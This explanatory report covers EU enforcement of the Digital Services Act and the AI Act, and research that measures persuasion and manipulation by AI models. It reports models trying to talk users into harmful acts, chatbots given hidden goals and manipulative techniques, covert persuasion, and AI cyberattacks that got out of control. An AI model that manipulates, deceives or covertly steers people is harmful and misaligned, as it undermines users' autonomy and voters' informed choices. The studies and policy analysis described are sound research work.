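The three cases about design that holds people's attention took between 24 and 33 months to reach preliminary findings, far longer than the cases that have produced fines. The Act sets no deadline for closing an investigation. The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the end of a breach, but each step it takes in the investigation restarts that period, generally up to a maximum of ten years.

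Virkkunen (2025), the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, replied in *Parliamentary question* that the Commission had taken "swift and decisive action" and was treating open cases as a priority. A more convincing defence of its pace is that companies have a right to see and answer the evidence and that a rushed decision may fail in court, but this explains only the later part of a case, once companies have findings to answer. AliExpress waited 15 months for such findings, and TikTok waited 33 months for findings on its feed.

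The Commission can order interim measures before it has proved a breach, if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. In April 2024 it threatened to use this power to suspend a programme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people with points for watching videos, because TikTok had launched it without assessing the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the programme within days, and the case ended in August, after 105 days, with a binding commitment from TikTok to withdraw the programme from the EU.

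That approach could suit a new chatbot feature, provided the Commission hears about the risk early. It works less well for harm that becomes visible only after months of use. After 33 months, the Commission might be ruling on a model that nobody used any more.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge whether the delays are justified. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a study of the X case, calls enforcement substantially opaque because few legal documents about the investigations' methods, sources and results are public.

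### Vague duties

Companies can fairly object that "reasonable, proportionate and effective" gives them little idea of how much they must do. The Commission partly accepted this point when it fined AliExpress, treating the Act's recent introduction as a mitigating factor. Jahangir infers that later fines could be higher.

The Commission's findings also make the duties more specific. After the AliExpress decision, a marketplace should know that it has to compare the number of its moderators with their workload, use metrics that show whether banned products return, and study its own recommendations. These duties are clear from a plain reading of the law, so AliExpress's complaint about proportionality is stronger than any claim that it could not have known what to do.

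The objection is stronger against the TikTok findings. Selling a counterfeit toy clearly breaks the rules, but no rule limits how many videos about sadness TikTok can show someone in a row. The right limit may differ between a grieving adult who finds them comforting and a 14-year-old who can't stop watching. The Commission could avoid setting an arbitrary limit by requiring TikTok to measure how quickly its feed narrows and what happens to vulnerable users, and then to show that its changes help.

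### Free speech and pressure from Washington

US officials have criticised the Act as online censorship, an argument that deserves attention even from people who distrust its political use. A company that can be fined up to 6% of its turnover for neglecting a risk has a reason to remove doubtful posts, and the people who would have read them may never know. The Act tells companies to consider free expression, but they seem more likely to be fined for leaving a harmful post online than for deleting a harmless one.

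The fines imposed so far give the charge little support. They concern misleading check marks, closed archives, researchers' access to data, and illegal goods, and none punishes a platform for carrying lawful opinions. The Commission also enforces duties that protect speakers. On 30 November 2026, it bound Meta to its promises to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

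The rabbit-hole case is a harder test because most videos about sadness or weight are lawful and some help people. TikTok could show fewer of them to everyone, including those who look for support, or it could stop the feed from narrowing so fast and leave the videos available to anyone who searches for them. The second remedy limits speech much less, so the Commission would answer the censorship charge better if it explicitly asked for it.

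The dispute is also about trade and jurisdiction. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its fine, and on 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X. ABC News reported that the department accused the Commission of trying to control American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". X serves tens of millions of people in the EU and has its European base in Ireland, so this argument seems to apply, at most, to other companies in its group.

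Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU has a sovereign right to protect its citizens by law and that the court would decide on the evidence. He did not expect the case to affect relations with Washington, including tariff talks.

It is hard to tell whether American pressure has changed the Commission's decisions. Both fines for weak risk assessments went to Chinese marketplaces, while the only American company fined by July 2026 received the smallest fine, for other breaches. This could reflect political caution, but it is also easier to prove that a marketplace sells illegal goods than that a feed causes harm. The Commission has since issued two sets of preliminary findings against Meta, which suggests that pressure has not stopped its cases against American companies.

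The Board thought some of the measures in X's action plan were insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after further clarifications from X, according to Jahangir. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) dates the acceptance to 15 July. The clarifications may have resolved the Board's concerns, and the audit of X's corrections should help show whether they did.

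## How persuasion and manipulation by AI models are measured

The Commission could test AliExpress's safeguards by looking for illegal products on its site. Manipulation by a chatbot is harder to find, because an answer that looks harmless may change someone's mind unfairly, and a crudely manipulative one may have no effect. Researchers therefore use separate tests for what a model attempts, which techniques it uses, and how its answers affect users.

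### Attempts, techniques and effects

Suppose a financial firm tells its chatbot to steer customers towards a risky fund. An evaluator could ask three questions about it.

| Question | Usual test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot attempt to persuade, or refuse? | Give it the instruction and have another model classify its replies | Whether anybody would be convinced |
| Does it use manipulative techniques, such as inventing a deadline? | Search its replies for a list of known techniques | Techniques that aren't on the list |
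| Do customers' beliefs or actions change? | Run a randomised experiment with people | Whether the chatbot influenced them fairly |

A model can do well on one test and badly on another. A chatbot that calmly quotes a fund's past returns may bring in more investment than one that falsely claims the offer ends tonight, because some customers will realize the deadline isn't real. A tactic that fails with 20 test customers may still work on a few of the next 20,000.

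### A benchmark of attempts

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures models' attempts to persuade. It covers 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions and conspiracy theories to violence and other acts that nearly everyone considers wrong.

Researchers instruct the tested model to persuade a user to accept each statement. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and also judges whether each of the tested model's replies is an attempt to persuade. Because no human takes part, researchers can include topics that would be unethical to test on people, such as joining a terrorist group. A run takes about ten minutes for a model available online.

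When GPT-4o was the tested model, it refused all 100 requests for direct help with clearly harmful acts, but in 59 of the 100 cases it tried to persuade a user to commit the same act. A developer that had tested only requests for help would have thought the safeguards worked.

The judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of the messages they checked. But it could not reliably grade how strong a persuasion attempt was, so APE records only whether the model made one.

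In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the clearly harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made them about 90% of the time at its low reasoning setting, which limits how much the model works through a problem before it replies, and about 25% at the high setting. An evaluator who tried only one setting could badly misjudge the model. The rates for successive Gemini Pro versions also rose and fell without a clear trend, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

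APE mostly measures whether a model obeys a harmful instruction. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a ready-made version of the benchmark, includes a baseline run without the instruction to persuade, which comes closer to testing what a model does on its own initiative. However, a few exchanges are too short to detect influence that builds up over weeks.

### Counting manipulative techniques

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both techniques and effects. They ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which relies on evidence and is open about its goal.

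Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of roughly equal size:

- One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques.
- Another talked to a version with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information.
- The control group read cards that favoured one side.

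Another model then searched the public policy conversations for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency, making people doubt their surroundings, and making them doubt their own perception. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8% from the other version.

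In the public policy experiment, both versions beat the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to sign a petition, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions. If techniques were a good guide to effects, the manipulative version should have changed many more minds. It did do better than the other version on at least one measure of belief in the investment and health experiments.

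People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other groups. These correlations don't show that guilt backfires, because a chatbot might appeal to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

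The experiments compared a chatbot with cards that were themselves one-sided, so the results don't show its effect relative to no persuasive material. Results for India differed significantly from those for the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The experiments included no EU country, so a European regulator would have to be careful about applying the figures there.

### Experiments on changing minds

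In most experiments on political persuasion, participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group discusses a neutral topic. The effect is the difference between the groups' second ratings.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, used this design with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

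The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

These results cast doubt on how well the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations identifies persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times more computation would add about 1.6 points, less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. They also took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a tenth of the threshold's computation. The comparison is slightly unfair because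 the model choosing the replies was a version of GPT-4o.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checks, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling another model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

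Elections are a harder test of persuasion than policy issues because voters often have firm views about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The abstract reports larger effects on candidate preference than video advertisements typically have. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

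Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, directly compared chatbots with advertisements. They tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, the models in the first experiment raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video by a human advocate. The chatbots had more time to persuade people, since the video lasted at most a minute and a typical conversation had seven turns.

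The results also show that a test can easily rank models wrongly. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 came second of the four models when it was simply told to persuade, but last when it was told to supply information. An evaluator who used only one of these instructions would have reached a different conclusion about which model to worry about, depending on which one they chose.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

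Newer models have also been more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional fundraisers in 18,978 text conversations. The models outperformed the debaters by 4.6 points and the fundraisers by 5.9. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

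Speed seems to explain most of the models' advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and reply length, the models did no better than coached debaters. This suggests that the interface affects how persuasive a chatbot is, and that a developer could make a model less persuasive by shortening its replies.

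The effects faded considerably in every experiment that followed people up.

| Outcome | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Views on British policy, GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% of the effect |
| Preferences between candidates | More than a month | About a third |
| Views on British policy, newer models | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Donations to charity | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

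The figure for candidates comes from Fabio Giglietto's notes on the *Nature* study. The researchers testing newer models waited much longer before asking participants again, so the table doesn't show that these models have less lasting effects. The human persuaders' effect on policy views was no longer detectable after 5 to 10 months. Some of the chatbots' effect lasted, which makes it less likely that participants had only been telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

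### From beliefs to actions

A changed opinion matters more if the person acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

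Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on attitudes was almost uncorrelated with the effect on petition signatures (r = 0.05). The fact-heavy approach was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. One reason may be that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

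This result comes from only 15 combinations and is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.5, so attitudes and actions may be more closely linked than it suggests. Even so, a developer could not safely use a test of opinions to rule out an effect on behaviour, because a chatbot could get a candidate's supporters to vote without changing anyone's opinion of the candidate.

In the contest with fundraisers, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The chatbot raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. A pound is very little to risk, and neither experiment shows whether a chatbot could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

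### Simulated users

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes use a model to simulate the human, as in APE. This works fairly well for measuring persuasion attempts, because they are judged by what the tested model writes. When Kowal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated user, GPT-4o's rate of harmful attempts rose only from 64% to 71%.

Simulated users are much less reliable for measuring effects. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each human participant with a model that was given the person's demographic and personality data. The models could not predict participants' final beliefs unless they were also given the initial ones. Adding the initial beliefs helped, but this is a modest achievement because most people's later opinions are close to their earlier ones. The models also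 failed to predict which comments people would find convincing, which is the prediction that matters most in a persuasion test.

The choice of simulated user can change which model looks more dangerous. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared an ordinary simulated user with one whose beliefs form a network of probabilities, so that a change in one belief affects others. A naive persuader made the ordinary user more convinced (+0.076) but not the network-based one (−0.069). The ranking of leading models as persuaders also depended on which user was simulated. The network-based user was rated more human-like, but a model gave the ratings, so they are weak evidence that this user predicts real people better.

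In Google DeepMind's study, manipulative techniques were more common in simulated conversations than in real ones, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently from people. A model that rarely manipulates anyone in practice could therefore fail a simulated test, or its developer could spend effort removing techniques that real users don't provoke.

### How many people a test needs

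People's opinions vary widely for reasons that have nothing to do with a chatbot, so an experiment needs many participants to detect a small effect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's ratings vary. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the groups don't differ. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist.

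Suppose opinion is measured on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, and a developer wants to know whether a new model shifts opinion by 2 points more than the old one. The developer needs 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4 = 2,450 people per group. Participants in the contest with debaters earned about £12 an hour, so a 20-minute session would cost about £4 per person.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Pay for both groups |
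|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 392 | About £3,100 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | About £19,600 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | About £78,400 |

Halving the difference a study aims to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. Researchers can reduce that number by adjusting for each person's initial opinion. If ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8, detecting a 2-point difference requires only about 880 people per group.

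A large developer could easily afford one such test for each release. But each test covers only one subject, one population and one set of instructions, and the Google DeepMind results suggest that its findings can't safely be applied to others. Testing three subjects in three countries would take 44,100 people without the adjustment. Testing one subject in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 117,600, and finding nearly 5,000 new Maltese speakers for every release would soon become impossible.

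Developers could run human experiments only for major releases and rely on automated tests of attempts and techniques for the rest, but they might then miss a minor update that changes how persuasive the model is. The two versions of GPT-4o, which had the same name, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. An experiment with about 800 people per group would probably have caught that difference.

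Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A developer that tested 20 releases at the 5% significance level would expect one false alarm even if none of them was more persuasive than its predecessor.

Small experiments can instead make a model look safe. Kowal and colleagues criticise Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro for this. Google wrote that it had seen no evidence that the model manipulated people more effectively than its predecessor, although the odds of reversing someone's opinion had more than doubled on average. The margins of error were so wide that even this increase was not statistically significant. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the model is most likely more effective. That slightly overstates what such noisy data can support, but they are right that the test could not show that the model was safe. Even with 2,450 people per group, a measured effect of exactly zero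 would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way.

### Small effects and large audiences

Researchers disagree about how much these effects matter outside experiments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Experiments skip the first step by paying people to read. Considering both steps, they judged that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, but that the risk would grow as more people used them.

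The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

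Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, the first shift would be 0.85 points and the second 9 points.

Hidden persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot found an opening for it in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people in the group never encountered the subject of basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Velez and colleagues estimate that the message also had little effect on people who received it because of the experiment, at 0.068 standard deviations. Passages mentioning basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot persuaded openly.

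Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it less during the experiment. Velez and colleagues infer that a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. That risk would deter a company only if users have alternatives and work out why they dislike the product.

The tenfold gap between open and hidden persuasion probably overstates the difference in lasting influence, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. If it faded as GPT-4o's effect did in the *Levers* experiments, about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, roughly four times the hidden effect. If only 14% remained, as in the contest with debaters after 5 to 10 months, the effect would be about 0.05 standard deviations.

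Some people worry about even small persuasive effects because the audience is large. Velez and colleagues estimate that hidden persuasion would move about 1% of votes in a referendum on basic income. Among 10 million voters, that would be 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close contest. But their margin of error runs from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain, so the experiment can't rule out a negligible effect or a large one. Participants also had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, so ordinary users might encounter the message less often.

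Rival messages would reduce the effect further. In most experiments nobody argues back, while voters in a campaign hear from both sides and may already have made up their minds. If both campaigns used equally good chatbots, much of their influence might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying the chatbots could then hold the advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

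People can also ignore political conversation. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom to vote for. These figures are reassuring about the average user but less so about the people who do ask, because a model can give them a slanted answer without first covertly steering the conversation toward politics. A campaign can also start conversations by text message, without waiting for anyone to raise politics with a chatbot.

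The evidence therefore gives little reason to fear that a general chatbot could change a whole country's opinion by slipping remarks into everyday conversations. The evidence is much weaker for people who seek advice from a chatbot or depend on one emotionally. Few people care deeply about basic income, and four weeks is a short time to get to know a chatbot. None of these experiments measured whether a companion chatbot can keep a lonely person from ending a conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues list companionship among the subjects still to be tested.

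### When the persuasion is accurate

A chatbot can change a parent's view of a vaccine as much with accurate figures as with invented ones, so a regulatory limit on persuasiveness would penalise honest explanations as well as lies.

Persuasion is harder to distinguish from manipulation in politics, because people disagree about which outcome is good. Argyle (2025) writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep authority. Ideally, voters consider the evidence for several views and change their minds when they meet a better argument. A chatbot that helped them do this would be useful even if it changed many votes.

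Whether accurate persuasion leaves people better informed also depends on what it replaces. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so an imperfect chatbot might still be an improvement. They also found that the models' accuracy varied widely and that participants could barely detect the difference. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at just 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. An evaluator therefore has to check the claims independently instead of asking users whether they felt deceived.

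Checking every claim for accuracy wouldn't catch a chatbot that misleads voters by choosing which true facts to mention. Google DeepMind's definition of rational persuasion requires openness about the goal, so a chatbot with a hidden political aim would fail that standard however accurate it was. But the eight techniques DeepMind counted don't include leaving things out or concealing a goal, so a calm, one-sided answer could pass the test. Conversely, an honest warning to a smoker about lung cancer might count as an appeal to fear.

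Measurement is also difficult because the AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically inflict such harm to test whether a model can cause it, so the experiments use petitions, small bonuses and invented supplements.

Researchers could test selective persuasion by showing participants the most important facts the chatbot left out, telling them its goal, and then asking for their opinion again. If most kept their new view, the chatbot had probably given them good reasons for it, but if most changed back, its success had depended on their not knowing those facts or its goal.

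## How general-purpose models are now assessed for manipulation

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. A voluntary code gives more detail and requires its signatories to always examine the risk of harmful manipulation. But developers still choose most of the tests and decide how much risk to accept, and they publish only part of the results.

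### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", mostly those above the Act's computation threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, lists four duties for their developers:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model;
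- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The article does not mention manipulation, but the Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include it. The Commission counts harmful manipulation among the risks these developers must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

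Article 55 requires developers to test their models using "standardised protocols and tools", but there is no standard test for manipulation. Chen, Kalla and Le found that changing the instruction alone can change how models rank.

The duty to report incidents will probably reveal little about political manipulation. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A chatbot that talks a user into suicide clearly meets this definition, but the developer of a chatbot that misleads 100,000 voters could argue that no serious incident has occurred.

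### New powers from August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before that date into compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026. It postpones most rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028 but does not change the dates for general-purpose models.

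The Commission's enforcement powers therefore took effect on schedule. 高 (2026) lists them in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also make a developer take a model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

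The Commission can evaluate a model only to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It may hire outside experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. An API would be enough to test how often a model attempts manipulation when instructed to, but officials would also need data on real conversations to find out how the model influences its actual users.

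The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of use after release. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

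Cybersecurity has since taken up much of the Office's attention. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. None of the requests reported by early December was specifically about manipulation, but the questions about outside evaluators and monitoring could produce useful information about it.

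The Office may not have enough people to do much testing itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and manipulation is only one of the risks they cover. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100 people, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

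### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of meeting Article 55.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Signing doesn't protect a company from enforcement. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and lawmakers confirmed in the 2026 amendments that it creates no presumption of conformity.

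Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It emphasises influence that is exerted over several turns of conversation or that people can't reasonably detect.

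This definition fits a covert election campaign or an attempt to deceive a minister better than it fits emotional dependence. A companion chatbot that has learned to keep lonely people talking may have no strategy, and it influences each user separately. The developer could still count the combined effect on millions of users as a risk to a large population, or identify dependence as a separate systemic risk. CSET notes that developers are expected to look beyond the four named risks to others affecting public health, safety and fundamental rights, but the developer would still decide whether to assess dependence.

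### An election scenario

For each risk, a signatory has to write scenarios, gather background information, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and monitor the model after release. For example, a developer preparing a new model might consider a scenario in which a political campaign tells it to talk privately with undecided voters and invent facts that play on each voter's worries.

The developer would first study sources other than the model, such as research on persuasion, records of past incidents and the capabilities of competing models. It would then evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art, which should include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code covers models, not finished products, but Samwald and colleagues want developers to consider the software that others will foreseeably build around a model. In this scenario, the developer should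 therefore test the model with the campaign's instructions and a memory of earlier conversations.

Next, the developer has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code doesn't prescribe a formula, but a simple model might be:

votes changed = voters contacted × share who reply × share persuaded × share still persuaded on election day

To take invented figures, if a campaign contacted 2 million voters, 5% replied, 3% of those were persuaded and a third of the effect lasted, it would change 2,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 × ⅓ = 1,000 votes. If 20% replied, it would change 4,000.

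A persuasion experiment can measure the third number and, with a follow-up survey, the fourth. The first two depend on the campaign's budget and on how willing people are to talk to a chatbot. A developer that reports only its model's persuasiveness has therefore not estimated the risk. Its estimate could also be wrong by a factor of four because of a number that no test of the model could provide.

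The Code has a clear advantage over the DSA in timing. Signatories must complete a full assessment before they release a model, and run lighter, often automated, tests at chosen points throughout its development and use. They must also review their safety framework at least every 12 months. Under the DSA, a company may decide that a new model is not a feature with a "critical impact" and wait for the next yearly assessment.

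### Deciding what is acceptable

A signatory may release its model only if it judges the risk acceptable. To judge this, it must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what the model can do, and allow a safety margin. At least one tier must be one the model hasn't reached. In its framework, the signatory must justify these tiers and describe the safeguards each one would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

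The Code doesn't specify where the tiers should be. One developer could set its first tier for manipulation at a 5-point change in opinion and another at 15 points, and both could report that their models were below their own first tier. Companies that assess their platforms under the DSA have the same freedom, which makes their scores hard to compare. The AI Office is in a somewhat better position than readers of those reports, because it receives each framework unredacted within five business days of its confirmation and can question the tiers.

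### Outside evaluators and publication

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, with two exemptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and found none who were qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty.

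The first exemption is risky for manipulation because a developer can rely partly on benchmark scores to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, and benchmarks mostly record attempts to persuade, not how well those attempts work. Such a benchmark could easily give the same score to two models that change opinions to different degrees, as two versions of GPT-4o did.

The second exemption is reasonable in principle, since few organisations can run large persuasion experiments. It would be easier to accept if developers had to publish their reasons for rejecting candidates.

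By the time it releases a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report with its assessment, its evaluation results and the safeguards it has adopted. It must update the report if the risks change materially. The Office must keep confidential any information it obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information.

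Outsiders therefore get less information than they do under the DSA. Holznagel and others could see from published audit reports which duties the auditors had skipped and which tests they had run. Nobody outside the AI Office could do the same with a Model Report unless the developer chose to publish it in detail.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and they treat manipulation very differently.

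Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe additional harm could reasonably be expected. The threshold is not numerical, so whether a model reaches it depends largely on how Google tests for it.

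In Google DeepMind's own experiments, instructing Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate people more than tripled the share of its replies that contained manipulative techniques, but made no significant difference to opinions on public policy. The instruction would therefore count as dangerous under a threshold based on techniques but not under one based on effects, at least on that subject. Google's wording favours effects, which is sensible for estimating harm. But measuring effects requires large experiments, and Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro relied on results too noisy to rule out a substantial increase in effect.

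OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion, after the model's text proved more persuasive than human writing in three of 12 comparisons. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not meet the new criteria for tracked risks, which include severe harm that is either immediate or irreversible. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

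A reasonable argument for this is that the harm a persuasive model does depends heavily on who uses it and how many people they reach, which a company can see better after release. But bans and investigations work only if the company can see how people use its models. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, and it can't monitor campaigns that run them on their own computers. Requiring harm to be immediate or irreversible also nearly guarantees that gradual influence on elections won't qualify, however serious it becomes.

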